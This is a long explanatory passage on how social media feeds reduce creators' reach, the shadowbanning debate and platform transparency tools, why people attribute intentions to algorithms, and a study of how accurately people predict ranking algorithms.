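One case shows why the cause is hard to identify. In a newspaper column reposted by the news site Prasashan, Bloomer, who runs an art studio in Berkeley, California, describes how her Instagram posts stopped reaching people while she was promoting a class on raising anti-racist children. "It felt like I was being punished," she said. She wondered whether Instagram objected to the word "anti-racist", but she never found out.

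Instagram might have limited her account for breaking a rule. A classifier might have flagged a phrase. The ranking model might have predicted that her followers would be less interested in an advertisement than in her usual posts. Or her posts might have done badly that week by chance. The table shows what a creator could expect to see in each case.

| Cause | What happens | What the creator might notice | What would help to confirm it |
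|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sanction | Staff limit an account or post because they think it broke a rule | A sudden fall, often across many posts, that ends when the limit expires | A notice, or the platform's record of the decision |
| Automatic visibility filter | A classifier flags a post, and software hides it from some viewers | Followers react as usual, but almost no strangers see the post | A list of labels, or view counts that separate followers from strangers |
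| Low predicted score | The ranking model expects viewers to ignore or dislike the post | Reach varies by topic, format and audience | The predicted scores, which creators cannot normally see |
| Chance or competition | Other posts win the available places, or an unusual success ends | Reach returns to its usual level, or falls for many creators at once | A long record of similar posts |

Only a deliberate sanction is clearly a punishment, because somebody imposes it for something the creator did. An automatic filter is more like a speed camera. People decided what it should catch and what should happen next, but nobody has to review each case, and it can penalise someone who did nothing wrong. A low predicted score doesn't involve any accusation.

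Even so, a low score can easily feel like a punishment. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that if a post's predicted negative reactions outweigh the positive ones, X's software compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a better balance. The infuriating post invented earlier to illustrate X's weights would still have a slightly positive total if the predicted chance of a report rose to 13 in 10,000. At 14 in 10,000, the total would turn negative and the post would drop to the bottom of that viewer's ranking. If this happened with many viewers at once, its author's reach could collapse even though no one had limited it.

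Posts with links are a real example. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* examined the code that X released in January 2026. The model predicted 19 kinds of engagement, but clicking on an external link was not one of them. The code had no rule against links, but a post whose main attraction was its link would get no credit for those clicks. PPC Land calls this indirect censorship, which overstates the evidence, because reading the code does not show how many people saw such posts. Still, people chose which reactions the model would predict, so the effect was not simply an accident of machine learning. The August version does predict whether a viewer will open a link.

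A low predicted score might also explain the widespread belief that platforms punish creators for taking a break. X's system finds candidate posts partly from each viewer's recent activity. During a break, followers have no new posts from the creator to like or reply to, so when the creator returns, the followers' recent activity contains less evidence of interest. This is conjecture, and X's code doesn't show how YouTube's system works. But it shows how the prediction "take a month off and you'll lose reach" could be correct on a platform that has no rule about breaks.

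One of Bishop's vloggers said that an update had sent one of her videos to half a million views, but that the algorithm "hasn't been so kind since". Chance could explain the drop, since an exceptional success tends to be followed by a more ordinary result, whatever the algorithm does. Competition is also hard for creators to see. X's model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so a post can keep the same score and still lose its place when higher-scoring posts arrive.

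### X's two sets of visibility rules

X is the best platform for seeing how an automatic filter works, because its August 2026 release included much of the relevant code. Its visibility system, which is separate from ranking, can allow a post, put it behind a warning that viewers can tap through, or drop it.

The stricter rules for strangers' posts include 26 checks that don't apply when the viewer follows the author, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The difference makes sense because some of X's spam classifiers aim for "high recall", which means catching as much spam as possible even if more innocent posts get flagged. A viewer loses little when a stranger's post is wrongly hidden, since they never asked to see it, as they did with posts from people they follow.

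This difference can mislead creators, however, because followers may truthfully report that they can see a post while X is withholding it from everyone else. That hurts creators who are trying to grow, since they need to reach people who don't follow them yet. A reply can also disappear through no fault of its author, because X dropped the post it depends on.

*Excluded to reduce gameability*, a blog post by Clayton Bax of Onyx Digital Intelligence, traces how X handles coordinated replies suspected of being spam. The software considers only threads at least two levels deep that begin with a post by someone with at least 1,000 followers. A language model then flags suspected spam in the thread. Ordinary code discards the result if the model flagged fewer than two posts, if it did not flag the newest reply, or if the person who started the thread has already replied to the newest reply's author.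 Otherwise, the software sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label that can limit its visibility.

The checks suggest that X's engineers were worried about false accusations, but the checks can't eliminate them. A person whose reply drops in the ranking may reasonably feel punished even if no employee has ever read it.

X deliberately reduces the reach of some kinds of post and account, even when the author has broken no rule. For instance, it added a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with electoral law. X's *Our approach to recommendations* also lists kinds of account that the company chooses not to recommend, including those it labels as state-affiliated media.

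### How common are shadowbans?

Creators usually call a hidden penalty a "shadowban", meaning that the platform has made an account or post less visible without telling its author. The term covers secret sanctions and filters. Applying it to a low predicted score isn't useful, because every unpopular post would then count as shadowbanned.

*Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) checked Twitter accounts for signs of shadowbanning, which is when a platform hides or demotes an account or its posts. The study tested a stratified random sample of about 25,000 American accounts at several points in 2020 and 2021, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Shadowbans were relatively rare. Twitter was more likely to shadowban accounts that behaved like bots and less likely to shadowban verified accounts.

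The result for bot-like accounts fits an automatic spam filter better than deliberate punishment. But such a filter might also mistake some creators for bots, since they post frequently and on a schedule because they think the algorithm rewards it. Inforrm (2022), a media-law blog, lists other traits associated with shadowbans: accounts less than two weeks old with fewer than 200 followers, uncivil language, and pictures posted without text. A beginner could easily have two of these traits without doing anything wrong.

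*An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021) found little evidence that Twitter was more likely to shadowban right-wing accounts after controlling for incivility, bot-like behaviour and the size of an account's network. Similar accounts on the left and right therefore faced similar odds, but the overall rates could still differ if one side's accounts more often had those traits.

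In an audit of this kind, outsiders can test whether an account appears in search or whether a reply is hidden behind an extra click, but they can't easily test whether a post has dropped from fifth to fiftieth place in thousands of personalised feeds. The sample also represented American Twitter users, few of whom earn a living on the platform, and the company has since replaced its ranking system.

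Surveys can show how many users suspect that a platform has punished them, but not whether it did. Gabriel Nicholas's 2022 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, drew on a survey of 1,205 social media users in the United States, according to Built In's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?*. MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* reports that 9.2 per cent believed a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year. The figure was 8.1 per cent for Facebook, 4.1 per cent for Twitter, 3.8 per cent for Instagram and 3.2 per cent for TikTok.

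Comparing the 9.2 per cent with the audit does not show that most of these people were wrong, because the survey covered a whole year on any platform, while the audit tested one platform on particular days. Respondents also had no way to check, so some may have mistaken an unpopular post for a shadowban, and others may have been shadowbanned without noticing.

### "Shadowbanning is not a thing"

Instagram, X, TikTok and Facebook have all distanced themselves from shadowbanning or denied that it happens on their services, according to the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*, which summarises a study of marginalised users who believe it does. *Making sense of glitches* describes how Instagram attributed the temporary disappearance of accounts to "technical glitches", and argues that such explanations seem to call users' technical knowledge into question.

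Platforms openly do something very similar to what creators call punishment, but under other names. In *Do Not Recommend*, Gillespie (2022) describes how several major platforms reduce the visibility of content without removing it, and how they justify this. He argues that researchers should treat such reduction as a form of content moderation, not as a separate category called "recommendation". If it is moderation, the platform has made a decision about the creator rather than simply not chosen a post, and the creator might expect a reason and an appeal.

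Meta, which owns Instagram, calls some accounts "non-recommendable". The Advocate's *Instagram Is Blocking LGBTQ+ Accounts* explains that Instagram shows these accounts only to people who already follow them. For a creator who needs new viewers, this restriction matters much more than whether Meta calls it a shadowban.

Kelley Cotter argues that platforms harm users when they deny what users have observed about an algorithm, which she calls "black box gaslighting". *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (Cotter, 2023) draws on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and on online discussions of the dispute over shadowbanning. Because only the platform can see its algorithm, people assume that it knows best. Its denials therefore make users doubt what they know and make their criticism less credible to everyone else. Cotter sees secrecy as only part of the problem, because a company can also use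 its authority over a secret to discredit people who have partly worked it out.

The platforms' denials are sometimes defensible. "Shadowban" once meant making a forum member invisible to everyone but themselves, and a spokesperson who has this meaning in mind can honestly deny doing it. Many complaints are probably mistaken as well, since creators can't distinguish a filter from a low score, and the Twitter audit found shadowbans to be rare. Technical faults also happen, and a brief fault would look the same as a brief sanction to the people affected. In 2018, Twitter's search bar briefly stopped suggesting the names of several Republican politicians, as Nicholas recalls in his essay *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*, and Republicans accused the company of shadowbanning.

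Companies also have a reason for secrecy, because spammers can use any explanation to improve their next attempt. X withheld the instructions for its spam-detecting language model to make the system harder to game, according to a comment in the code. That is a reasonable defence of keeping a classifier's instructions secret, but a weaker defence of hiding a restriction from the person it affects, and it doesn't justify denying that such restrictions exist. Thakur's *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* summarises a compromise recommended by CDT, that companies should publish all the circumstances in which they will moderate people's content without informing them. Such a list would at least let creators know that the practice exists, while revealing little to spammers.

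In everyday speech, "gaslighting" means deliberately making someone doubt their own mind, so the word implies intent. Cotter's evidence from influencers can show that denials had this effect on them, but not what company officials intended. Her criticism doesn't depend on intent, because a company misleads people when it answers a question about reduced reach with a denial based on a narrow definition.

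### Telling people about restrictions

European law now treats hidden demotion as a real practice. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons for restricting the visibility of their content, and its preamble lists demotion in ranking and shadow banning among these restrictions. Elsewhere, creators mostly depend on what companies choose to disclose.

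Instagram's Account Status feature is supposed to tell people about such limits. *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed 100 people who post pole-dancing content on Instagram about how well it works. The LSE's summary, *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators*, quotes Are's conclusion that the tool left users feeling "scammed and gaslit" and was "merely performative". The survey shows what a heavily moderated group thinks of the notices, but it didn't measure how often Instagram restricts such accounts or how many restrictions the tool fails to report.

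X began testing its own version, "Under the Hood", in August 2026. The company said it wanted people to be able to find out for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach". Social Media Today reports that the test covered a random selection of eligible accounts at least a year old. Users who had posted at least ten times in the past month could download a file showing any labels X had applied to their account or posts during the past calendar month, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. In September, X extended the feature to tell users when local laws had reduced their posts' visibility (Washenko, 2026).

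This is better than a flat denial, because a creator can point to a label. But labels don't cover everything that reduces reach. In a second blog post, Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, Bax found a gap in the code that handles replies. Before applying a spam label, the software checks whether the author has a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to governments and international organisations. If so, it skips the label but can still set the reply's ranking score to zero. A tool that lists only labels would not reveal this to the author. Bax had not seen one of the downloaded files, which might contain more than labels, and only X knows how often it demotes replies without labelling them.

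For most creators, the greater limitation is that the file lists labels but not low predicted scores. A spam label is good evidence that a filter flagged a post, and the creator can look for the reason. But a creator whose file is empty may have had no posts flagged and still lost half their views, because the model predicted less interest or because other people's posts did better.

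## Why do people find intention in a feed?

In 2021 the actress and director Natalie Morales posted a TikTok video about getting to direct a Hollywood film after years of rejections and odd jobs. She captioned it, "If you're seeing this the algorithm wants you to follow your dream". Several viewers replied that they would. Morales used a popular format in which creators say a video is meant for whoever sees it. These videos are the clearest case of people finding intention in a feed, because the creator openly invites viewers to treat a recommendation as a message.

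*In FYP We Trust* (Cotter, DeCook and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "algorithmic conspirituality" for the beliefs behind such videos. People who hold these beliefs find a personal, often revelatory meaning in a recommendation and attribute it to a cosmic force working through the algorithm. The word "conspirituality" comes from Charlotte Ward and David Voas, who used it in 2011 for a mixture of New Age belief and conspiracy thinking. Its followers believe that nothing happens by accident and that everything is connected.

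The "FYP" in the title is the For You page, TikTok's main feed. Many of its videos come from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so the viewer can't explain why they appeared by saying that a friend posted them.

### Why the message seems to fit

In one video that Cotter and her colleagues examined, a woman tells viewers that they once asked her to bring them a reminder when they needed it. She says they are going through a transitional period, have dormant talents and shouldn't live in fear. She points out that she has added no hashtags, caption or music. One commenter, who had stopped working about a month earlier and was worried about money, called the timing "immaculate".

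TikTok can match a video to viewers without hashtags, though creators mention that a video has none to suggest that it can't. The software also uses how long people watch a video and whether they like it, share it or comment on it, so the reactions of early viewers help it find more people like them.

A message this vague would also suit many people by chance. Suppose TikTok showed a video with such a message to 100,000 people picked at random, 2 per cent of them had recently lost a job or a partner, and one in twenty of those left a comment. The video would collect 100 comments about its perfect timing. Each commenter would be surprised, and none would see the 98,000 people whom the message didn't fit. A system that matches videos to viewers would do better than chance.

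*Algorithmic conspirituality* (Kanthawala, Cotter and colleagues, 2025) describes a creator who made three versions of one video and told viewers that the version they saw was how they would spend 2021. One promised a healthy relationship, another money and the third an "hourglass body". Whichever version viewers saw would look as if it had been chosen for them.

The same researchers analysed 289 TikTok videos and identified five dimensions of algorithmic conspirituality. A single video can show several of them.

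- **Relational:** the creator assumes that viewers share an identity or experience with them, and often offers comfort or advice.
- **Injunctive:** the creator presents the video as a sign that viewers should do something, such as leave the Mormon Church, take a break or go and smoke.
- **Personal:** the creator appears to address one particular viewer, though often in terms that would suit many.
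- **Spiritual:** the creator treats the recommendation as a prophecy or blessing, and may ask viewers to "claim" a better future by liking the video.
- **Conspiratorial:** viewers suspect that TikTok knows more about them than it should.

Only the spiritual dimension clearly involves a higher power. Commenters who express the conspiratorial dimension usually address TikTok itself. One woman watched a video about mean people just after somebody had been mean to her, and wrote that it was proof the app had "heard it all". Her claim is about surveillance, and whether it is true doesn't depend on a higher power.

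Kanthawala and her colleagues worry that the format makes health messages more persuasive, whether they are helpful or harmful. Under a video presented as a sign to smoke, one commenter thanked the creator for the reminder. The researchers studied videos and comments but did not track whether viewers smoked more. They also found many of the videos by searching for phrases such as "this is a sign", so the collection can't show how common the format is.

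### Half-believing

A comment is poor evidence of what its writer believes, since people also write comments to join in a joke. Cotter, Ritchart and colleagues therefore held focus groups and interviews with 25 TikTok users for *If you're reading this, it's meant for you* (2024). They found that participants examined their own reactions to these videos and tried to reconcile a logical explanation with a mystical one, a response the researchers call "reflexive ambivalence".

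In a Penn State News Q&A, Cotter explains that everyone the team interviewed understood to some degree that the feed was a computational process. Most did not want to believe it was anything more, and one called the idea "goofy". But some had taken a recommendation as divine intervention, typically when it fitted them extraordinarily well, when they were in a heightened emotional state, or when they already held spiritual beliefs. Some saw the algorithm as a conduit for a higher power, while others didn't clearly separate the two. Cotter compares this to reading horoscopes that people would say they don't believe in.

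Knowing how a feed works may not dispel the sense that it has intentions, because the mechanism and the intention can explain different things. In the 1930s the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa explained the collapse of a granary. They knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they blamed witchcraft for the fact that it fell when those particular people were sitting under it. A TikTok user can likewise know that the software recommends break-up videos to people who watch them, and still wonder why this one appeared on the night their own relationship ended. The right answer is often coincidence, but that is unsatisfying to someone who is upset.

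The people who make such videos are equally hard to sort into believers and unbelievers. De, Cotter and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 of them for *Whoever needs to see it, will see it*. From what the interviewees said, the researchers classed three as religious and seven as spiritual, but could not tell with the other four. Three of the videos that led to the interviews had no religious or spiritual content, and one used the format to advertise Mackinac Island in Michigan.

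Before posting, one Christian creator prays that the Lord will show the video only to those who should see it. Another left out anything that might help the algorithm place her video, as a test of her relationship with God. If the algorithm delivered the video, she said, that was fine, and if God did, "that's even better". The test could hardly have failed, because people who found the message fitting would tell her so, and she would never hear from most of those who didn't.

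Other creators described the format as a hook. One copied it from a video about a break-up that he had watched to the end, although he wasn't going through one. His videos did worse whenever he left the phrase out. Another had learned from a pastor to say "you" even to a crowd of 10,000, so that every listener would feel addressed. Creators often had more than one motive. The creator who set God a test, for example, also followed trends to draw people to her page.

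### Blessed by the algorithm

Religious language about algorithms is older than these videos. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, collected 181 tweets containing that phrase, posted between September 2014 and October 2019. The best-known tweet was by Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, who reported in March 2018 that a driver for the taxi app Lyft had said they were having a great day and had been "blessed by the algorithm".

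Singler, an anthropologist, sorted the tweets into seven types. The counts below add up to more than 181 because some tweets fitted two types and are included in both.

| Type of tweet | Number |
|---|---|
| General statements, such as "Today, I have been blessed by the algorithm" | 55 |
| Success or failure of something the user posted | 40 |
| Luck in app-based work such as driving | 36 |
| Good recommendations of music or videos | 29 |
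| Explicit religious elements, such as prayers or altars | 26 |
| Negative remarks | 10 |
| References to science fiction | 4 |

Only 26 of the 181 tweets, about one in seven, used religious language beyond the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", and several of those were plainly jokes. In the earliest tweet, the writer said that Trident gum's Facebook updates would be "blessed by the Algorithm" because Trident had money, which was a practical claim about paid reach in mock-religious words.

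Singler doesn't think this makes the tweets harmless. She argues that people slip between parody, metaphor and claims about how the world works, and that jokes can feed into belief. In earlier work, she showed how online conversation helped give new religious movements a tradition to refer to. That is a reason to take the phrase seriously, but 181 tweets over five years can't show that anyone moved from joking to believing.

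She also searched for "cursed by the algorithm" and found only seven tweets. But "blessed" is an everyday boast on social media, and someone whose views have collapsed is more likely to write "shadowbanned" than "cursed", so the difference in counts is not good evidence that people credit algorithms with their luck far more often than they blame them for their misfortunes.

### Triangles, robots and unfair games

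Long before feeds existed, psychologists were studying how readily people see intentions in moving objects. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944), 34 undergraduate women watched a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The women then wrote down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" once. The others all saw living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story.

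The researchers asked a second group of 36 women to treat the shapes as people, and the women agreed closely about the shapes' characters. Thirty-five of them used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle, and half thought that two men were fighting over a woman. When a third group of 44 watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One woman saw a prisoner and his executioners, and another saw Man, Woman and Evil struggling with Fate. Similarly, two users might both feel that an algorithm wants something but have quite different ideas of what it wants.

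The women were right to see a purpose in the movements, because Heider and Simmel had moved the pieces a little at a time between exposures to produce fights and chases. The viewers described that purpose as the triangles' own, but this does not show that they thought cardboard could be jealous.

People anthropomorphize when they ascribe human mental states or character to something that isn't human. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) tried to explain why people do this on some occasions and not others. Their theory has three factors. The first, "elicited agent knowledge", is how readily a thing brings to mind what people know about human beings, including themselves. The second, "effectance motivation", is the wish to understand and predict other agents and deal with them effectively. The third, "sociality motivation", is the wish for company. People should therefore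 anthropomorphize most when a thing seems human, when they strongly want to predict it, or when they are lonely.

The second factor matters most for feeds. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested it on gadgets and robots, and *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) summarises the experiments. In the first study, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were also more inclined to say that the computers had minds. Malfunctions may lead people to attribute minds to computers, or people who treat a computer as a person may pay more attention to its malfunctions.

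The researchers avoided that problem in three further studies by showing participants gadgets and robots that behaved either predictably or unpredictably. Participants ascribed more mental states to the unpredictable ones, and brain scans showed more activity in regions associated with thinking about minds. In another study, everyone watched videos of a robot, but only some were paid to predict what it would do. Those who were paid anthropomorphized it more, which suggests that the need to predict matters as well as the robot's behaviour.

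Humanizing a thing also makes people feel that they understand it. In another study, participants watched short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a robot. The researchers told them to write about two of the four as if they were human and about the other two objectively. Participants felt better able to predict the ones they had humanized. The researchers measured only this feeling, and Waytz says it is unclear whether anthropomorphism gives people any real mastery.

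Bad outcomes have a similar effect. In experiments Carey Morewedge published in 2009, which Waytz also summarises, people played money games with an unknown partner. They were more likely to infer that the partner was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer after a loss or an unfair offer. Waytz attributes this to people feeling a greater need to explain bad outcomes than good ones. Unlike these players, a creator who loses half their views knows that software is involved, so the equivalent inference would be that somebody at the company, or something in the software, meant to harm them.

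The third factor also has some support. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports a study of 178 people that replicated earlier evidence that lonely people anthropomorphize more. Reminding people of a close, supportive relationship reduced the tendency. This may be relevant to "meant for you" videos, since one creator in De's study said he was trying to reach people who had nobody else to encourage them.

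### Is there a hyperactive agency detector?

Some researchers think people evolved to see agents everywhere. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) that mistaking a boulder for a bear is safer than the reverse. The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed a "hyperactive agent detection device", a mental mechanism that leads people to detect agents on very slight evidence, and used it to help explain belief in gods and spirits.

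Suppose that being caught by a bear is 1,000 times as bad as running from a boulder, and that the shape is a bear with probability *p*. Running is the better choice whenever 1,000 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means whenever *p* is above roughly 0.1 per cent. A person who follows this rule will run from many boulders and be right to do so, although the calculation doesn't justify believing that any of those boulders is a bear.

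The evidence for such a device is weaker than the argument for it. Supporters often cite Heider and Simmel, and a 2003 experiment in which Barrett and Amanda Johnson had people describe marbles moved by an electromagnet. Participants who controlled the magnet rarely attributed intentions to the marbles, while those who didn't control it used intentional language significantly more often. Both experiments show that people readily describe movement in terms of intentions, but people would probably do the same if they had learned, over a lifetime among other people, that intentions are a good way to explain things that move. Neither experiment measured how often people detect an agent that isn't there, and without that rate it makes little sense to call the detector hyperactive.

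The hypothesis also predicts that people will detect more agents when they feel threatened. David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk tested this in experiments published in 2019 and found little support for it. Waytz disagrees that the tendency to detect agents is always active. He thinks people attribute minds to things only when something, such as uncertainty, prompts them to, which is why some participants saw intentions in the marbles and others did not.

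Even if people have a mental device for detecting agents, it may not explain why they find intention in a feed. The device is supposed to react instantly to a noise or a movement, and people usually correct a false alarm when they take a second look. Folk theories of algorithms develop over weeks of use and conversation. A feed also involves many real agents, including the people who made the videos and the company that set the weights, so someone who senses a purpose behind it isn't necessarily wrong.

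### What is it about a feed?

Opacity alone can't explain why people personify a feed, though it is the most obvious reason. Few people know how a refrigerator works, but they seldom think it has wishes, because it does the same thing every day. A feed keeps changing. One creator in De's study had a video with 3 million views and another with 3,000, and could not explain the difference. Another had concluded that the algorithm was "its own beast" and that trying to understand it was pointless. Several posted whatever came to mind and trusted that the right people would see it. Their situation closely resembles the one in the gadget experiments, except that the creators could also lose an audience and, in some cases, clients.

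If unpredictability leads people to personify software, creators should do it more than ordinary viewers, since their results vary more and they have a stronger reason to predict them. Creators do seem to personify algorithms more. Most viewers explain their feeds by what they have liked and watched, while the German-speaking YouTubers in the study by Buder and colleagues described an intentional, human-like algorithm. But creators also talk to each other about algorithms far more than viewers do, and they may have learned to describe them this way from one another.

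If Morewedge's results carry over, unexplained losses should make people more likely to see intention in a feed. A creator whose reach collapses has suffered a bad outcome, wants an explanation and usually gets none. A notice saying that a spam filter had flagged a post would give them a specific cause to dispute. Nobody has shown that such notices make creators less likely to say the system holds a grudge, although platforms that send them could easily test this.

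The TikTok users felt the presence of a higher power when a recommendation was extraordinarily good, not when the feed behaved erratically, so unpredictability doesn't explain their reaction. The first factor in the theory of Epley and his colleagues may explain it better. A perfectly chosen present usually comes from somebody who knows you well and has been thinking about you, so when software chooses equally well, it is natural to feel that something knows you. The Spotify users who called the service their little buddy felt this way.

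The format of the videos probably encourages people to find intention in a feed. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper on robots, lists a human-like shape, a voice and gestures among the features that lead people to anthropomorphize a machine. A ranking formula has none of these, but the videos it selects show people who have all of them. In a "meant for you" video, a person looks into the camera and says "you" just when the software has selected the video for the viewer. The viewer may easily attribute the speaker's warmth to the software.

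### Three meanings of "wants"

Someone who says that the algorithm wants replies may be using a figure of speech, making a working prediction or stating a literal belief. The words are the same in each case, so researchers need other evidence to tell which the speaker means.

| Meaning | What the speaker thinks | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of speech | Posts with replies tend to do well | The speaker happily accepts a version without "wants" |
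| Working prediction | Treating the software as if it were after replies is a good way to guess what it will do | The speaker uses the supposed goal to forecast new cases, and gives it up if the forecasts fail |
| Literal belief | The software really has wishes | The speaker maintains this under direct questioning, and expects the software to have other attitudes too, such as resentment |

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the approach in the second row, predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, the "intentional stance." People do this with chess computers without supposing that the computers want to win. Whether predicting a system's behavior successfully could ever make it true that the system has aims is a separate, philosophical question.

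The tweet about Trident gum belongs in the first row of the table. The creator who kept using a phrase because his videos did worse without it belongs in the second, however he would put it himself. The creator who prays before posting has a literal belief, but it is about God. If God is using the algorithm to deliver videos, the algorithm needn't want anything. The woman who thought TikTok had overheard her may also have had a literal belief, about a company's use of microphones. None of these people clearly thought that the software itself had wishes.

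Kanthawala and her colleagues suggest that users see the algorithm as an actor independent of its developers. They cite comments such as one whose writer was commenting so that the algorithm would bring them back for part two. But that comment is at least as consistent with the writer predicting that commenting will affect later recommendations, which is a reasonable guess about how the software works.

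Well-chosen direct questions would help. Someone who says "I know it's just code" may still think it has a mind. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites research in which children ascribed psychological states to technologies that they judged not to be biological. Ratings are ambiguous too. A person may agree that an unreliable gadget has a mind because "it has a mind of its own" is an ordinary way of calling something unreliable. The brain scans make it less likely that the participants were only choosing a phrase, but people also think about minds when they read a novel, without believing that its characters exist.

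It would be more informative to pay participants for correctly forecasting which of two posts a feed will rank higher, then change the ranking rule and tell them it has changed. Participants who were making a working prediction should switch to the new rule. Those who literally believe the algorithm dislikes them should expect it to dislike them after the change too. If participants talk about what the algorithm wants but ignore this when forecasting, the talk is probably a figure of speech. Some people would still not fit any of these three categories, since the TikTok users moved between logical and mystical explanations while thinking about a single video.

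Very little of this evidence comes from recommender systems. Waytz and his colleagues experimented with gadgets and robots, Barrett and Johnson with marbles, and Morewedge with money games. The researchers who studied TikTok and Twitter collected videos, comments, tweets and interviews with a few dozen people. These show the language people use and some of the occasions when they partly mean it literally. The researchers did not test whether changing how predictable a feed is, or how well it fits its user, leads people to attribute more intention to it.

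## How well do people's theories predict what an algorithm will do?

People predict a ranking algorithm's choices well when it follows one familiar idea, such as putting the posts with the most likes first, but otherwise they do little better than guessing. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* by having 1,250 people in the United States forecast the choices of 25 ranking algorithms. Interviews can't show how accurate people's predictions are, because they record beliefs without testing them.

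### Which of two posts ranks higher?

Each participant saw a feed of political Twitter posts ranked by one of the 25 algorithms. The researchers didn't say how the algorithm worked. Participants could see each post's text, date and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views. Six posts came from the top of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom, and participants could add more. After studying the feed for at least a minute, they looked at pairs of new posts and chose the one that the algorithm would rank higher. The first ten pairs were practice, with feedback after each. Thirty more followed without feedback, and participants earned ten cents for every correct answer beyond fifteen.

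The researchers expected people to succeed only with algorithms that were "available", "compact" and "aligned". An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind when someone looks at the feed, compact if a person can treat that idea as a single thing, and aligned if the person and the software get the same results when they apply the idea. This sense of "aligned" is different from aligning an AI system with human values. The table shows how the researchers classified six of the algorithms.

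| What the algorithm puts first | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The best-written posts, as judged by the language model GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posts with the most first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Posts with the highest value of likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| The most caring posts, as judged by a rather inaccurate model | Yes | Yes | No |
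| Posts that score well on a mixture of caring and commas | No | No | No |

Five of the 25 algorithms met all three criteria, and participants predicted their choices correctly 85 per cent of the time. They were right 54 per cent of the time for the other twenty, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 79.6 per cent for even the least predictable of the five, and 61.6 per cent for the most predictable of the twenty. Meeting only one or two of the criteria didn't make an algorithm detectably easier to predict.

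The complexity of the software affected people's predictions much less than one might expect. GPT-4o is a large neural network, but people can guess which of two posts it will rate as better written, because its ratings are similar to their own. Counting pronouns takes a few lines of code, but hardly anybody noticed that the feed depended on it.

Popowski and colleagues go further and argue that the three criteria are both necessary and sufficient for accurate prediction. The evidence for this is weaker. The researchers themselves classified the algorithms. They also made five of them fail on alignment by randomly swapping some posts' ranks, so even someone who had worked out the rule would have made mistakes. An earlier version of the experiment included a rule that divided likes by views, which was supposed to fail on compactness, but participants predicted it clearly better than chance.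 The researchers traced this to other patterns in the posts and dropped the rule from the final experiment, partly because they found a rule with two ingredients hard to classify. If researchers can reclassify an algorithm that doesn't fit their theory after seeing the results, the theory is hard to refute.

### Right for the wrong reason

Only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that completely or closely matched their algorithm's rule, and 125 of them had one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria. Participants whose description matched completely predicted 97.5 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with an average of 55 per cent for those whose description was completely wrong.

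About 8 per cent of participants scored 80 per cent or more even though their theory matched the algorithm's rule weakly or not at all. One woman said she had put the post with fewer words on top. Her algorithm combined likes, retweets and views, but she still scored 87 per cent. Two people whose feed depended on first-person pronouns had nearly perfect scores because they marked down any post that was 15, 16 or 17 days old.

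These people succeeded because the feature they had noticed happened to go together with the one the algorithm used. The researchers measured how often two rules would put a pair of posts in the same order:

| Actual rule | What a participant might believe | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes first | Most views first | 100% |
| Best-written first | Least toxic first | 85% |
| Newest first | Right-wing posts first | 72% |
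| Best-written first | Left-wing posts first | 71% |

The last two rows matter for anyone who suspects a feed of political bias. A person who believed that the newest-first feed promoted right-wing posts would have been right about 72 per cent of the pairs, and would have kept finding confirmation, although the rule was not based on politics. The percentages apply only to this collection of posts and to pairs the researchers drew from opposite ends of the ranking. But similar coincidences could easily occur on a real platform if, say, one party's supporters post at busier times of day.

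To test this explanation, the researchers ran a follow-up using the rule that divided likes by views. They chose posts in which the correlations were missing, and participants' accuracy fell. A theory that relies on a correlation predicts well only while the correlation lasts, and it doesn't reliably show people how to change the outcome. The woman who went by word count could predict the order of the posts, but she couldn't have raised a post's rank by shortening it, because her algorithm ignored length.

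More than fifty participants described adding features to a simple theory after it gave them a wrong answer. One started with the time of posting and, after some wrong answers, ended up believing that the algorithm put newer posts first and then went by replies, retweets and likes. Another participant's theory was only that the ranking had something to do with views, retweets, dates and whether a post was about Trump or Biden. Because that theory doesn't specify how the features combine, it can explain almost any ranking afterwards but predicts very little. Real users may similarly keep several conflicting theories in case one of them explains the next surprise.

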